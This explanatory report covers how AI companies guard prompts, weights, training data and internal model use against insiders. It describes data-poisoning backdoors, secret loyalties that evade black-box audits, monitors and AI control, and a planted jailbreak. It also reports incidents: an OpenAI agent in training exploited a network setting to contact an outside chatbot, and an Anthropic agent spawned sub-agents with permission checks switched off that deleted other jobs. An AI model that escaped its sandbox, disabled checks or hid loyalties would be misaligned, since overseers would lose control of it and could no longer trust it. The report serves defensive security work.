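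OpenAI's rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. The fastest remedy was to change the live prompt, which is also the kind of change a malicious insider would want to make.

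### A supervised hotfix

A company that makes production read-only still needs a way to make hotfixes, which are urgent changes outside the normal release schedule. To make one, an engineer needs emergency or "break-glass" access, which is temporary extra permission that the company logs and reviews afterwards. AWS recommends adding friction, extra monitoring and a time limit, and making the controls on emergency changes at least as rigorous as those on normal ones.

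The normal release route gets part of its rigour from waiting, which is hard to reconcile with the speed a hotfix needs. A hotfix procedure can make up for this with closer supervision while the engineer works and a careful check the next day.

Often the company can go back to the last approved version instead of writing a hotfix. This introduces no new text, so it is reasonable to let the engineer on duty do it alone. An insider could still bring back an old version with a known weakness, but limiting the choice to recent versions would help.

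Suppose, though, that an assistant starts recommending twice the safe dose of a children's painkiller at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, and that the company cannot go back because the previous version had a security hole. The quickest fix is a line in the system prompt telling the assistant to refer such questions to a pharmacist. A supervised hotfix could go like this:

1. The engineer on duty declares an incident. The declaration should point to evidence, such as an alarm or a user's complaint. Otherwise an insider could get emergency access at any time by announcing an emergency.
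2. The engineer requests access, gives a reason and cites the incident number. Software checks that the incident is real and still open.
3. A second person approves the request. This person needs to be awake, to understand the problem and to be free to refuse.
4. The access system grants permission to edit this one prompt for one hour. The permission does not extend to the weights, users' conversations, the logs or any other prompt.
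5. The engineer makes the edit through a proxy, which records each command along with the old and new text.
6. A colleague watches the session live and can end it. The second person approved what the engineer proposed to do, and the colleague sees what the engineer actually does. At a small company one person may have to do both.
7. After an hour the permission expires, whether or not anyone remembers to withdraw it. An engineer who needs longer has to ask again.
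8. The next day, someone who took no part in the incident compares the log with the stated reason. The reviewer looks for anything the engineer did beyond the fix, and considers whether it could have waited for a normal release.
9. The engineer submits the new line as an ordinary change, and it goes through the usual review and tests. The live prompt and the recorded one now agree again.

Even an urgent edit can go through a short canary release. Ten minutes at 10 percent of traffic would expose about 7,000 of the assistant's 10 million daily conversations to the edit. That is probably too few to confirm that the advice on painkillers is now right, but enough to show if the new line has broken the assistant altogether.

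Tired people are likely to skip the last step. If they do, the next normal release will overwrite the live prompt with the recorded one, and the wrong dose will come back. Skipping the step also weakens security, because once staff are used to the live prompt differing from the record, they will not be suspicious of one more difference, even if an insider put it there. A program could compare the live prompt with the record every few minutes and raise an alarm about any difference that does not belong to an open incident.

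The procedure is weakest during a real emergency, when approvers are in a hurry and everybody expects unusual commands. An insider can wait for one rather than invent an incident. In a small team, the same two people may approve each other's requests month after month. For these reasons, the reviewer in step 8 should come from outside the team, and neither the engineer nor the approver should be able to edit the log.

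### When emergencies become routine

The main danger is that people start using emergency access for ordinary work. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists using manual emergency workflows to skip automated steps as a common mistake. If a normal release takes a day and an emergency one takes 20 minutes, an engineer with an impatient customer will find a reason to call the problem urgent. Each request may be defensible, but an approver who gets five a day will stop reading them closely, and the next-day reviews will pile up.

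A company can track emergency access with three numbers: how many times staff use it each month, what share of those uses somebody reviews, and how many hours each permission lasts. Multiplying the monthly uses by the hours each permission lasts, then dividing by the hours in a month, gives the average number of emergency permissions in force at any moment. The two companies in this table are invented.

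| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 4 | 90 |
| Share reviewed by the next working day | 100% | 40% |
| Average time until permission expires | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Average number of permissions in force at any moment | 0.006 | 1.5 |
| Unreviewed uses per month | 0 | 54 |

Both companies could truthfully tell a regulator that nobody has standing access to production. But at Company B, on average, someone can change the live system at any hour, and more than half of what they do gets no prompt review.

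Engineers can reduce the number of emergency sessions by doing several jobs in one long session, so duration matters too. A sudden drop in the number may mean that staff have found another way in. If nobody has used emergency access for a year, the company does not know whether it still works and should hold a drill. The share of sessions reviewed is the easiest figure to inflate, since a reviewer can close a case without opening the log. A company could test for this by occasionally planting a suspicious command in a practice session and seeing whether the reviewer notices.

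AWS suggests bringing the numbers down by searching access logs for actions that staff keep repeating, then automating those actions. If 60 of Company B's 90 uses are restarts of the same unreliable program, a reviewed restart command would eliminate two thirds of the total. AWS also recommends continually checking for permissions that people hold but don't use, and removing them.

A faster normal release process would also give staff less reason to bypass it. Amazon's teams often have separate release pipelines for code, configuration and infrastructure, so a failed test in one does not delay an unrelated change in another. An AI company could give prompts their own pipeline too. If approved prompt changes normally reached the first users within minutes, staff would have much less reason to request emergency access to edit a prompt.

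### Release gates for new models

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described something like a staged rollout for whole models. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages: research, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment to the public. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

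During research, OpenAI runs models in isolation from the internet because it does not yet think it can rely on the models' training alone to prevent harm. Once a model is deployed internally, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI considers this a major increase in risk and first tests, among other things, whether the model tries to get around security restrictions.

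日本時事新聞 reports that at this stage OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. The filters make it harder for most employees to misuse a new model before its release. They do less to prevent misuse by researchers, who work with models that have not yet completed their safety training.

OpenAI can also halt models centrally. Its *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt happens in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room breaks down, the models' output stops as well. A company would hesitate to build a public service that way, since every breakdown would cut off its customers, but it can tolerate the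 interruption in research.

The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to act, and deciding can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The company took about two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞, so a faster switch would have made little difference.

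OpenAI has proposed a further gate within the research stage, where Google's rules on reviewing every change fit least well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration and says it is still working on the framework.

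In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei (2026), says the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work on making AI more capable. Anthropic is treating this as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also announced a delay in training in the essay.

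A wait like this can also limit the damage from tampering. Researchers use models to write code and prepare training data, so a model that an insider has corrupted could corrupt its successors too. Two weeks gives testers time to find the problem first, if it appears often enough. Suppose that 2,000 employees each have 50 conversations a day with the new model during the wait and flag 5 percent of the faults they meet. They would almost certainly flag a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000, but would have only a 0.7 percent chance of flagging one that appears in one in 10 million.

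A gate's effectiveness also depends on who can waive it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group can check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral, so the company can shorten the 14-day period at any time.

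## Protecting system prompts, model weights and training data from unauthorised change

Read-only production and staged releases work best when somebody can judge a change by looking at it, which is much harder with training data than with code or a prompt. An engineer who wanted the assistant to favour Northmere Bank could leave the system prompt unchanged and add some conversations that praise the bank to the training data. Colleagues would review the training code and find nothing wrong. The build system would sign the package, the deployment check would accept the signature, and the company would release a model that recommends Northmere.

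How well a company can protect itself depends on what the insider tries to change. A colleague can check a system prompt by reading it. Nobody can check model weights that way, but they stop changing when training ends, so software can compare them with an approved copy. Weights still in training have no approved copy to compare against. Training data is also hard to check, because people can read any part of it but there is too much to read in full.

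### Prompts and filter settings

The ordinary review and release process works well for system prompts. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that a model may already contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or phrase, and an insider could put that phrase in the prompt. The reviewer would see a string that looks odd but harmless. A sensible rule would be to reject any text whose purpose the author cannot explain.

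Filter settings can go through the same process. An engineer who wants a safety classifier to block fewer requests has to change a number in a file, and a colleague can question the change. But the classifier is usually a trained model too. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers that are language models, which the company trained on synthetic examples of prohibited and permitted requests. An insider who corrupted those examples could weaken the filter without changing any settings, so a classifier's weights and data need the same protection as the main model's.

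### Released weights

An insider with access to the serving machines could train a corrupted model elsewhere and put it in place of the real one. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap. The defence uses the same kind of hash that protects software packages:

1. When training ends, the company computes a hash of the weights and signs it.
2. Before release, several people approve that version. Someone independent confirms that the model about to go live has the same hash, and a log records who approved it, what tests it passed and how it should behave.
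3. While the model is serving users, software periodically computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one.

Changing one number among trillions changes the hash, so this check catches small edits as well as wholesale swaps. But whoever controls the machine that does the checking could have it report the approved hash while it runs something else, which is a good reason to prefer a check enforced by hardware, as Banerjee and Aarne do.

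A matching hash proves only that the model is the one the company approved. If someone corrupted the model during training and the company then signed it, the corrupted version will pass the check.

### Weights in training

The weights change with every training step, so software can't check them against a fixed hash. Crude tampering is still detectable, because setting many weights to zero leaves obvious gaps and adding random noise makes the loss jump. The loss is a measure of the model's errors, and developers routinely record it at each checkpoint.

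A careful change might not affect the loss. To catch it, an auditor would need to start from one checkpoint, repeat the recorded training steps and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. But two runs on the same data normally give slightly different numbers, and an auditor cannot easily tell harmless differences from tampering. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on making training runs exactly repeatable.

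They also consider recording everything at every training step, including the weights before and after, the batch of data and the random seeds, but expect storage to become a bottleneck. If the weights take up one terabyte and training updates them 100,000 times, saving every version would take 100 petabytes, not counting the other records.

### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with a model's training. Standard performance tests usually reveal this kind of damage, because the model does worse at things the company already measures.

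Subversion makes the model serve somebody else's interests. Its simplest form is a constant bias, such as always recommending Northmere. A tester who asked the model about savings a few dozen times would notice this bias.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, which may be a phrase or some feature of the setting. For example, a coding model could write sound programs for everyone except one government department. The company cannot learn how the model responds to the trigger from tests that never contain it.

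A model with a secret loyalty may not need a fixed trigger. In the most advanced form, it would look for ways to advance the interests of whoever it serves, such as a foreign government or the company's own chief executive, and would adapt to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term threat. In 2026, they judged that models did not yet have the awareness and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf, but might soon.

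Outsiders can plant simple backdoors. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety training. But an outsider can't control whether planted text gets through the data filters or has the intended effect, whereas an insider working on post-training can read the filters, choose the examples and see the results.

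Some people who can influence training data are not clearly insiders or outsiders. Companies use ratings from the public in post-training, and a group of users could skew them by rating bad answers highly. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that companies also get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whose staff an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning public web pages.

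### How much poison it takes

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

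The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. It worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what an insider would do. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the total. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

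The evidence for the 250-document finding is narrower than people who quote it tend to suggest. It covers one simple behaviour, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

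More complicated behaviour probably takes more data to plant. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to favour a particular politician in particular circumstances. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger took fewer than 1,000 examples in their set-up. The models learned the loyalty much more slowly, and in the runs that mixed poisoned examples with ordinary conversations, the researchers showed the model poisoned examples about 48,000 times. An insider who wanted to plant a subtle loyalty might have to add a conspicuous amount of material to the dataset.

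### What a filter can do

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to work out how accurate a data filter would have to be. The 250 documents have 1,150 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), or about 287,000 poisoned tokens in total. A filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned tokens lets through one in a thousand, so the attacker must supply 287 million for 287,000 to survive.

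They then imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion in all.

| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker needs | Tokens | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,000 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even an extraordinarily accurate filter would let through enough poisoned data to compromise a model. They use a shorter document length than Souly and colleagues, who give an average of 1,680 tokens. Using that average raises the first and last token figures to 420,000 and 420 million but leaves the number of documents unchanged.

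The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment. It also assumes, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge, that the filter never rejects clean text. If the filter wrongly rejected one clean token in a thousand, it would discard 100 billion tokens of good text, and only about one rejected token in 350 would be poison. Staff who looked through the rejects would seldom find any.

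For insider threats, the most important assumption is that the filter has the same 99.9 percent chance of catching each poisoned document. That may be roughly true for an outsider who doesn't know how the filter works. Someone who has read its code can write documents that always get past it, so 250 documents are enough again.

The arithmetic is more encouraging for defenders than Banerjee and Aarne suggest. Suppose a company post-trains a model on a million examples. An insider could hide 250 malicious examples among them fairly easily, but hiding 250,000 would mean corrupting a quarter of the dataset, which somebody would surely notice. A good filter is therefore very useful in post-training, provided that the people who supply the data can't read or change the filter.

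Banerjee and Aarne want companies to split the filtering work between teams, so that few people understand all of it. They admit that this slows the work and may produce worse filters. Splitting the work also gives more power to the few who do see the whole pipeline.

### Guarding the data

A company can store approved data on write-once media, which nobody can alter, and keep copies in several places. It can also hash each dataset and check the hashes periodically. The hash would no longer match if the engineer added the Northmere conversations after approval, but write-once storage would preserve them if they were in the dataset from the start.

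Approval by a second person is supposed to close that gap, but it works less well for training data than for code. Lamerton and Roger's training set contained 60,237 conversations, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 1,000 hours. Reading a sample helps only if poisoned examples are common. If 250 examples in a million are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 2.5 percent chance of including at least one. The reviewer would have to read about 12,000 to have a 95 percent chance, and would still have to recognise the poisoned example.

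Second approval is more useful for decisions about how a dataset is managed, such as adding a new source, removing a filter or replacing one version with another, because a colleague can understand and question them. Banerjee and Aarne also want companies to log every transformation, so that investigators who find a poisoned model can trace which step introduced the poison. For text from the web, the record should include the address and date. For synthetic text, it should include the name of the model that generated it, because a model can pass a hidden trait to another model with the same origins through data that looks harmless.

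An insider may also replace the training data filter with a less accurate version instead of tampering with the data itself. A company can test for this by planting known bad samples and checking that the filter catches them. The samples need to change periodically, and the people who maintain the filter should not know which they are. Otherwise an insider could weaken the filter against everything except the test samples.

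Automatic screening can detect poisoned training data when the poison is not disguised. Lamerton and Roger had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate random samples of 100 conversations for how concerning they were. It picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. Banerjee and Aarne describe a disguised attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judge failed to remove the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also cite backdoors that a model infers from individually harmless examples, so that neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears anywhere in the data. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting either kind of attack.

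### Auditing the finished model

If poisoned data gets past the checks, the company can still examine the model. Black-box audits examine only a model's answers to questions. Lamerton and Roger tested several of these audits on models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They had trained each model to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit one politician, and to behave normally otherwise. In test conversations that met the hidden condition, the models encouraged such acts about 70 percent of the time, but they almost never did so for other politicians.

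The auditors' techniques included questioning the models directly, starting answers for them to complete, and letting them write both sides of a conversation. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never found it, nor did those who also knew which circumstances activated it. When the auditors knew the politician's name, success rates ranged from 0 to 17 percent, depending on the model and technique, but never exceeded 3 percent for the models trained on diluted poisoned data. Without the name, an automated auditing agent also could not reliably tell the corrupted models from untouched ones.

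The models were small and had one kind of loyalty, and each rate comes from only 30 answers. The result still makes it unwise to treat a clean black-box audit as evidence that a model has no narrow loyalty. It also suggests that an investigator who already suspects Northmere Bank is more likely to find the loyalty than one looking for anything unusual, so logs and tip-offs are valuable to auditors.

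A company can also audit its own models with white-box methods, which examine the weights and the patterns of activity they produce. Banerjee and Aarne report that these methods often catch backdoors that questioning the model misses. Lamerton and Roger cite experiments in which researchers used them to recover hidden objectives. Nobody has shown that these methods work against someone who knows about them and trains the model to evade them.

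If audits can't settle whether the model has been compromised, the company can assume that it may have been, restrict what it can do and monitor its behaviour in use. Researchers call this AI control, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least developed of the defences.

| What needs protection | What companies can do with existing tools | What still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and filter settings | Review each change; compare the live version with the approved one | Little |
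| Released weights | Sign a hash; have several people approve the release | Hardware checks that the serving machine cannot fake |
| Weights in training | Save checkpoints and watch the loss | Proving that a run followed its recorded steps |
| Training data | Write-once storage, logs, second approval, planted samples | Filters that find disguised poison without discarding much clean text |
| Finished model | Test for sabotage and constant bias | Finding backdoors and narrow loyalties reliably |

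Even the measures in the middle column can slow researchers down, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that friction to discourage companies from adopting them.

### Five levels of protection against theft

None of this prevents theft, because copying the weights doesn't change them and their hashes still match. RAND's (2024) framework for protecting weights covers only theft. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and described five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last.

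| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls and a record of access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | A log of every sensitive action, though insiders are outside this level's threat model |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of weights, limits on how many people have access, approval by two people, an insider threat programme |
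| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | At least a 24-hour wait before changes to the code that guards the weights, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters the place where the weights are |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2. At level 3, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly. RAND suggests other ways for them to work:

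- They use a program that runs the model for them and returns its answers, but gives no access to the weights.
- They run whatever code they like in a secure environment that lets only a trickle of data out.
- They work with the weights freely in a guarded room, on a network with no outside connection, and cannot take electronic devices in or out.

RAND would give at most 100 people the second kind of access and 50 the third. Only 20 should be able to copy the weights, and each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Nobody would hold access permanently. Employees who can reach the weights would undergo extensive screening every six months, and outside testers would use an employee's login to see how far an insider could get. RAND also wants companies to train staff to report worrying behaviour, citing a US Defense Department finding that people had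 noticed something beforehand in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data.

Limiting how fast data can leave a secure environment works as a defence because model weights are so large. In one of RAND's examples, the limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, at which a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to steal. RAND warns that a thief might settle for a compressed copy or part of the model, and recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. At a tenth, the theft would take about 28 years.

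In another of its examples, up to 50 researchers may each transfer out one gigabyte a month. A single dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes, but someone who had stolen all 50 logins could do it in two months. A company that says it limits outgoing data tells outsiders very little unless it also gives the rate.

RAND's experts largely agreed on security levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. In 2024, RAND believed no company could yet reach level 5.

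### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic adopted several of these ideas in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. It described more than 100 new controls, most of them standard practice at security-conscious companies. The controls were meant to stop people from stealing weights, and the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders.

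Anthropic employees who need access to model weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic expects this to make monitoring easier, because security staff will have fewer sessions to watch.

The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called this control preliminary and more experimental than the others, and did not publish a rate. It aims to set the limit low enough that a thief who has already broken in would very probably be caught before the transfer finished. As a side benefit, setting the limit required engineers to find out what data was leaving and why.

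Only approved programs can run on staff computers. Anthropic expects this to block less sophisticated malware. The restriction would do little to stop a dishonest employee, who can do plenty of harm with approved programs.

Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change to the code surrounding the weights and the security systems. Some changes also need extra reviews, and named teams own the most critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time but gives a model some influence over the code that protects models, so a corrupted version of Claude could help whoever corrupted it. Keeping human reviewers on the critical files reduces that risk.

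Requiring a second approval and code review makes both tampering and theft harder. Limits on outgoing data do nothing to stop a saboteur, who can make a small change without exporting large amounts of data.

### Secrets that people can remember

Some of an AI company's most valuable secrets are too small for any such limit to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, examines the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper, such as ways of cleaning data, changes to a model's design and training methods. Some of these insights fit in a few sentences, so an employee can read one on a screen, remember it and repeat it in conversation.

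Making production read-only does not keep a training method secret. A company cannot easily restrict staff to using the method through a program, as it can with weights, because researchers have to understand the method to improve it. The method also appears in code, design documents, slides and chat messages.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how attackers might obtain insights. The experts consistently named human intelligence as the top threat. This includes bribery and extortion, but also employees who say too much at conferences or over drinks. The experts also worried about former employees, and about internal AI assistants with access to the whole codebase, which might reveal a secret project to someone outside it.

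A thief who steals model weights has a working model at once. Using a stolen algorithmic insight requires computing power, data and engineers, but a rival that has them can apply the insight to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

Their main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Teams at the second of their five levels share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with lists of authorised members, along with an insider threat programme. The fourth separates the compartments with encryption, so that a planted employee should reach only one. The fifth forbids anyone to belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, bans remote work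 on the insights and may require staff to live on site. Few AI researchers would accept such a job, and the experts disagreed about whether the benefits could justify the disruption.

Dividing up knowledge among staff also makes tampering harder to notice. A data engineer who knows what the model is for may wonder why a dataset mentions one bank so often, while an engineer who sees only a single filtering step has no reason to. The company could give an independent reviewer read-only access to the whole pipeline, but this would add one more person who could steal all of it.

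## The case for monitoring staff as users are monitored

Some staff need the access that other controls are meant to remove. A tester measuring whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen needs a version that refuses nothing, and an abuse investigator has to read users' conversations. If the company withdrew this access, the testing and investigations would stop.

Supporters of monitoring would let privileged staff keep their access but check how they use it. AI companies already monitor customers this way. Filters block some requests, automated systems look for signs of misuse, and a person may read what those systems flag. On this view, an employee's requests should go through the same filters, logs and misuse checks as a customer's. Anyone whose job requires an exemption should get one that names the person, gives the reason and ends on a fixed date.

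Internal tools often have looser rules than products, for good reasons. Filters sometimes block legitimate work in biology or security. A model still in training may not have any filters yet, and researchers who run thousands of experiments don't want a filter to interrupt them. But an exemption for "internal use" covers anyone who gets internal access, which can include outsiders.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, acknowledges that internal tools can be less restricted than products. It says that once AI can automate research, a developer will probably need an internal usage policy with rules on what staff may do with models. Controls and monitoring would have to be strong enough to stop employees and contractors, including the CEO, from getting around those rules. Anthropic lists this among its recommendations for the whole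 industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

### Exemptions for named people

Anthropic has planned something similar for customers. Its safeguard plans dated October 2024 describe a vetting process for customers who need looser filters, which would consider how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their work is (Anthropic, 2026). In August 2026 it set conditions for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. In return for the reduced safeguards, Anthropic asked them to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and to have the monitor alert a person and end the test if the model leaves its agreed scope.

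The same terms could apply to an employee. Suppose a virologist on the testing team needs one model without its biology filter for a month. The company records the virologist's name, the model, the filter, the reason, the approver and the end date. The cybersecurity filter and the logging stay on. A tester may well need an answer that the biology filter would block, but rarely needs the request to go unlogged.

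The customer rules are only a minimum, because employees can do things that customers can't. Suppose the engineer who wants the assistant to recommend Northmere Bank has an internal model write 5,000 conversations praising the bank. A customer could request the same text for an advertising campaign, and a weapons filter wouldn't block it. The request looks suspicious only to someone who knows that this engineer can add text to the training data. The company therefore has to consider each employee's requests alongside the systems that employee can access.

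### From a log entry to an investigation

Monitoring starts with a complete log. For each use of an internal model, it should record who asked, which model and version answered, which filters were on, the request, the answer and any action the model took. For user data, it should record who opened which conversation and for what stated reason, because snooping may leave no other trace.

Classifiers then scan the log. Some run in real time and can block a request, while others run afterwards, when they can take longer and analyze many requests together. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic suggested that a small model that needs little compute could scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one.

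A harmful project can consist of requests that each seem harmless, so it matters to look at them together. This is Anthropic's main reason for moving towards 30-day data retention for its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document. The company says it caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time. Among staff, a similar pattern might be someone in billing asking 40 questions about virology over three weeks.

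Other alerts concern access itself. Software can compare employees' activity with their own past activity and with that of colleagues in the same job, and raise an alert when, for example, an engineer who normally opens two user conversations a month opens 300 in one evening. Anthropic's 2024 plans also included honeypots, decoys such as fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so an alert from a decoy deserves more attention than most.

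A human reviewer then reads each flag with enough context to judge it. The reviewer should not report to the flagged employee's manager, who might prefer not to hear about a problem. Reviewers also need monitoring, since anyone who can search everybody's logs can easily snoop. The company can log their searches and have a separate audit team check them.

These measures are a good defence against snooping and the misuse of unrestricted models, where a company can often step in before the worst happens. They are less suited to the theft of model weights, because an alert may arrive after the copy has been taken outside the company.

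Delaney and colleagues want regulators to see, among other evidence, what a company logs, but an average can hide poor logging of the least restricted models. Suppose staff at a company send 10 million queries a month to models with normal filters, and the company logs 99.9 percent of them. Another 150 people send 50,000 queries a month to models with reduced filters, and the company logs 60 percent of those. It could truthfully report that it logs 99.7 percent of internal use, although 20,000 queries a month to its least restricted models go unlogged. Regulators would learn more from three figures for each tier: how many people have access, how many of them can use models with reduced filters, and what share of that use the company logs.

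### Logs that administrators cannot edit

An administrator who can delete log entries can hide their own misuse or a colleague's. NIST advises giving the logs separate administrators, but those administrators can still edit them. A better defence is to make any edit detectable.

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. Suppose the first entry records that an engineer opened a user's conversation. The logging program computes a hash of that entry, then computes each later hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so that hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function. If someone changes the first entry, its hash no longer matches the recorded one, and neither does any hash after it.

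Someone with enough access could recompute the whole chain after making the change. To catch this, the program sends the latest hash every few minutes to a machine that the log's administrators can't reach, perhaps at an outside auditor. The rewritten chain will not match the hashes already stored there.

Checking a hash chain from the start is slow when the log is long. A hash tree, in which each hash is computed from the two below it, is quicker to check. An auditor who holds the top hash needs only 27 more hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to a log of 133 million, because each level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold, and 27 doublings give about 134 million.

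Hashes cannot reveal an event that the program never logged. In one incident in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and these agents were not monitored either. Staff found out because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but according to ai.rud.is it cannot confirm this because there is no record. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

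A company can look for missing records by generating known test events and checking that they arrive, and by raising an alarm when a normally busy source stops sending records. It can also check that its existing records are genuine. By October 2026, Anthropic was signing all the text its models exchange with internal systems, and this had caught one rare and harmless fault.

### "Eyes on everything"

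Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the most ambitious plan of this kind. The company says it wants to move towards an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development by 1 January 2027. It would keep central records of all critical development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. One purpose is to make sure nobody has manipulated the training of its models.

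The May 2026 version of the roadmap had the same target date. In its 19 October update, Anthropic reported finishing several other goals but not this one. It describes roadmap goals as public targets that it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments.

The August report, which covers events up to 15 July, shows that the company's internal monitoring was still incomplete. For most internal users, an automated system checked activity after it happened. Coverage ranged from every answer in some of the most common agent tools to less than one percent of some other traffic. A second stage filtered out false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models. It said it was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents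 with weaker protections.

Anthropic admits that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off, and left the details out of the public report. It also let a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks in February and March attacking the system. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time of the report.

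The system's main purpose is to catch misbehaving models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), says the monitors look for behavior such as a model deceiving its user, sabotaging its task, weakening security or making itself harder to observe. Some of these checks would also catch a dishonest employee, for example one who used an agent to weaken security. But a model that faithfully carries out an employee's bad instructions has neither deceived its user nor sabotaged the task. A system meant to catch insiders has to check whether the employee should have given the instruction.

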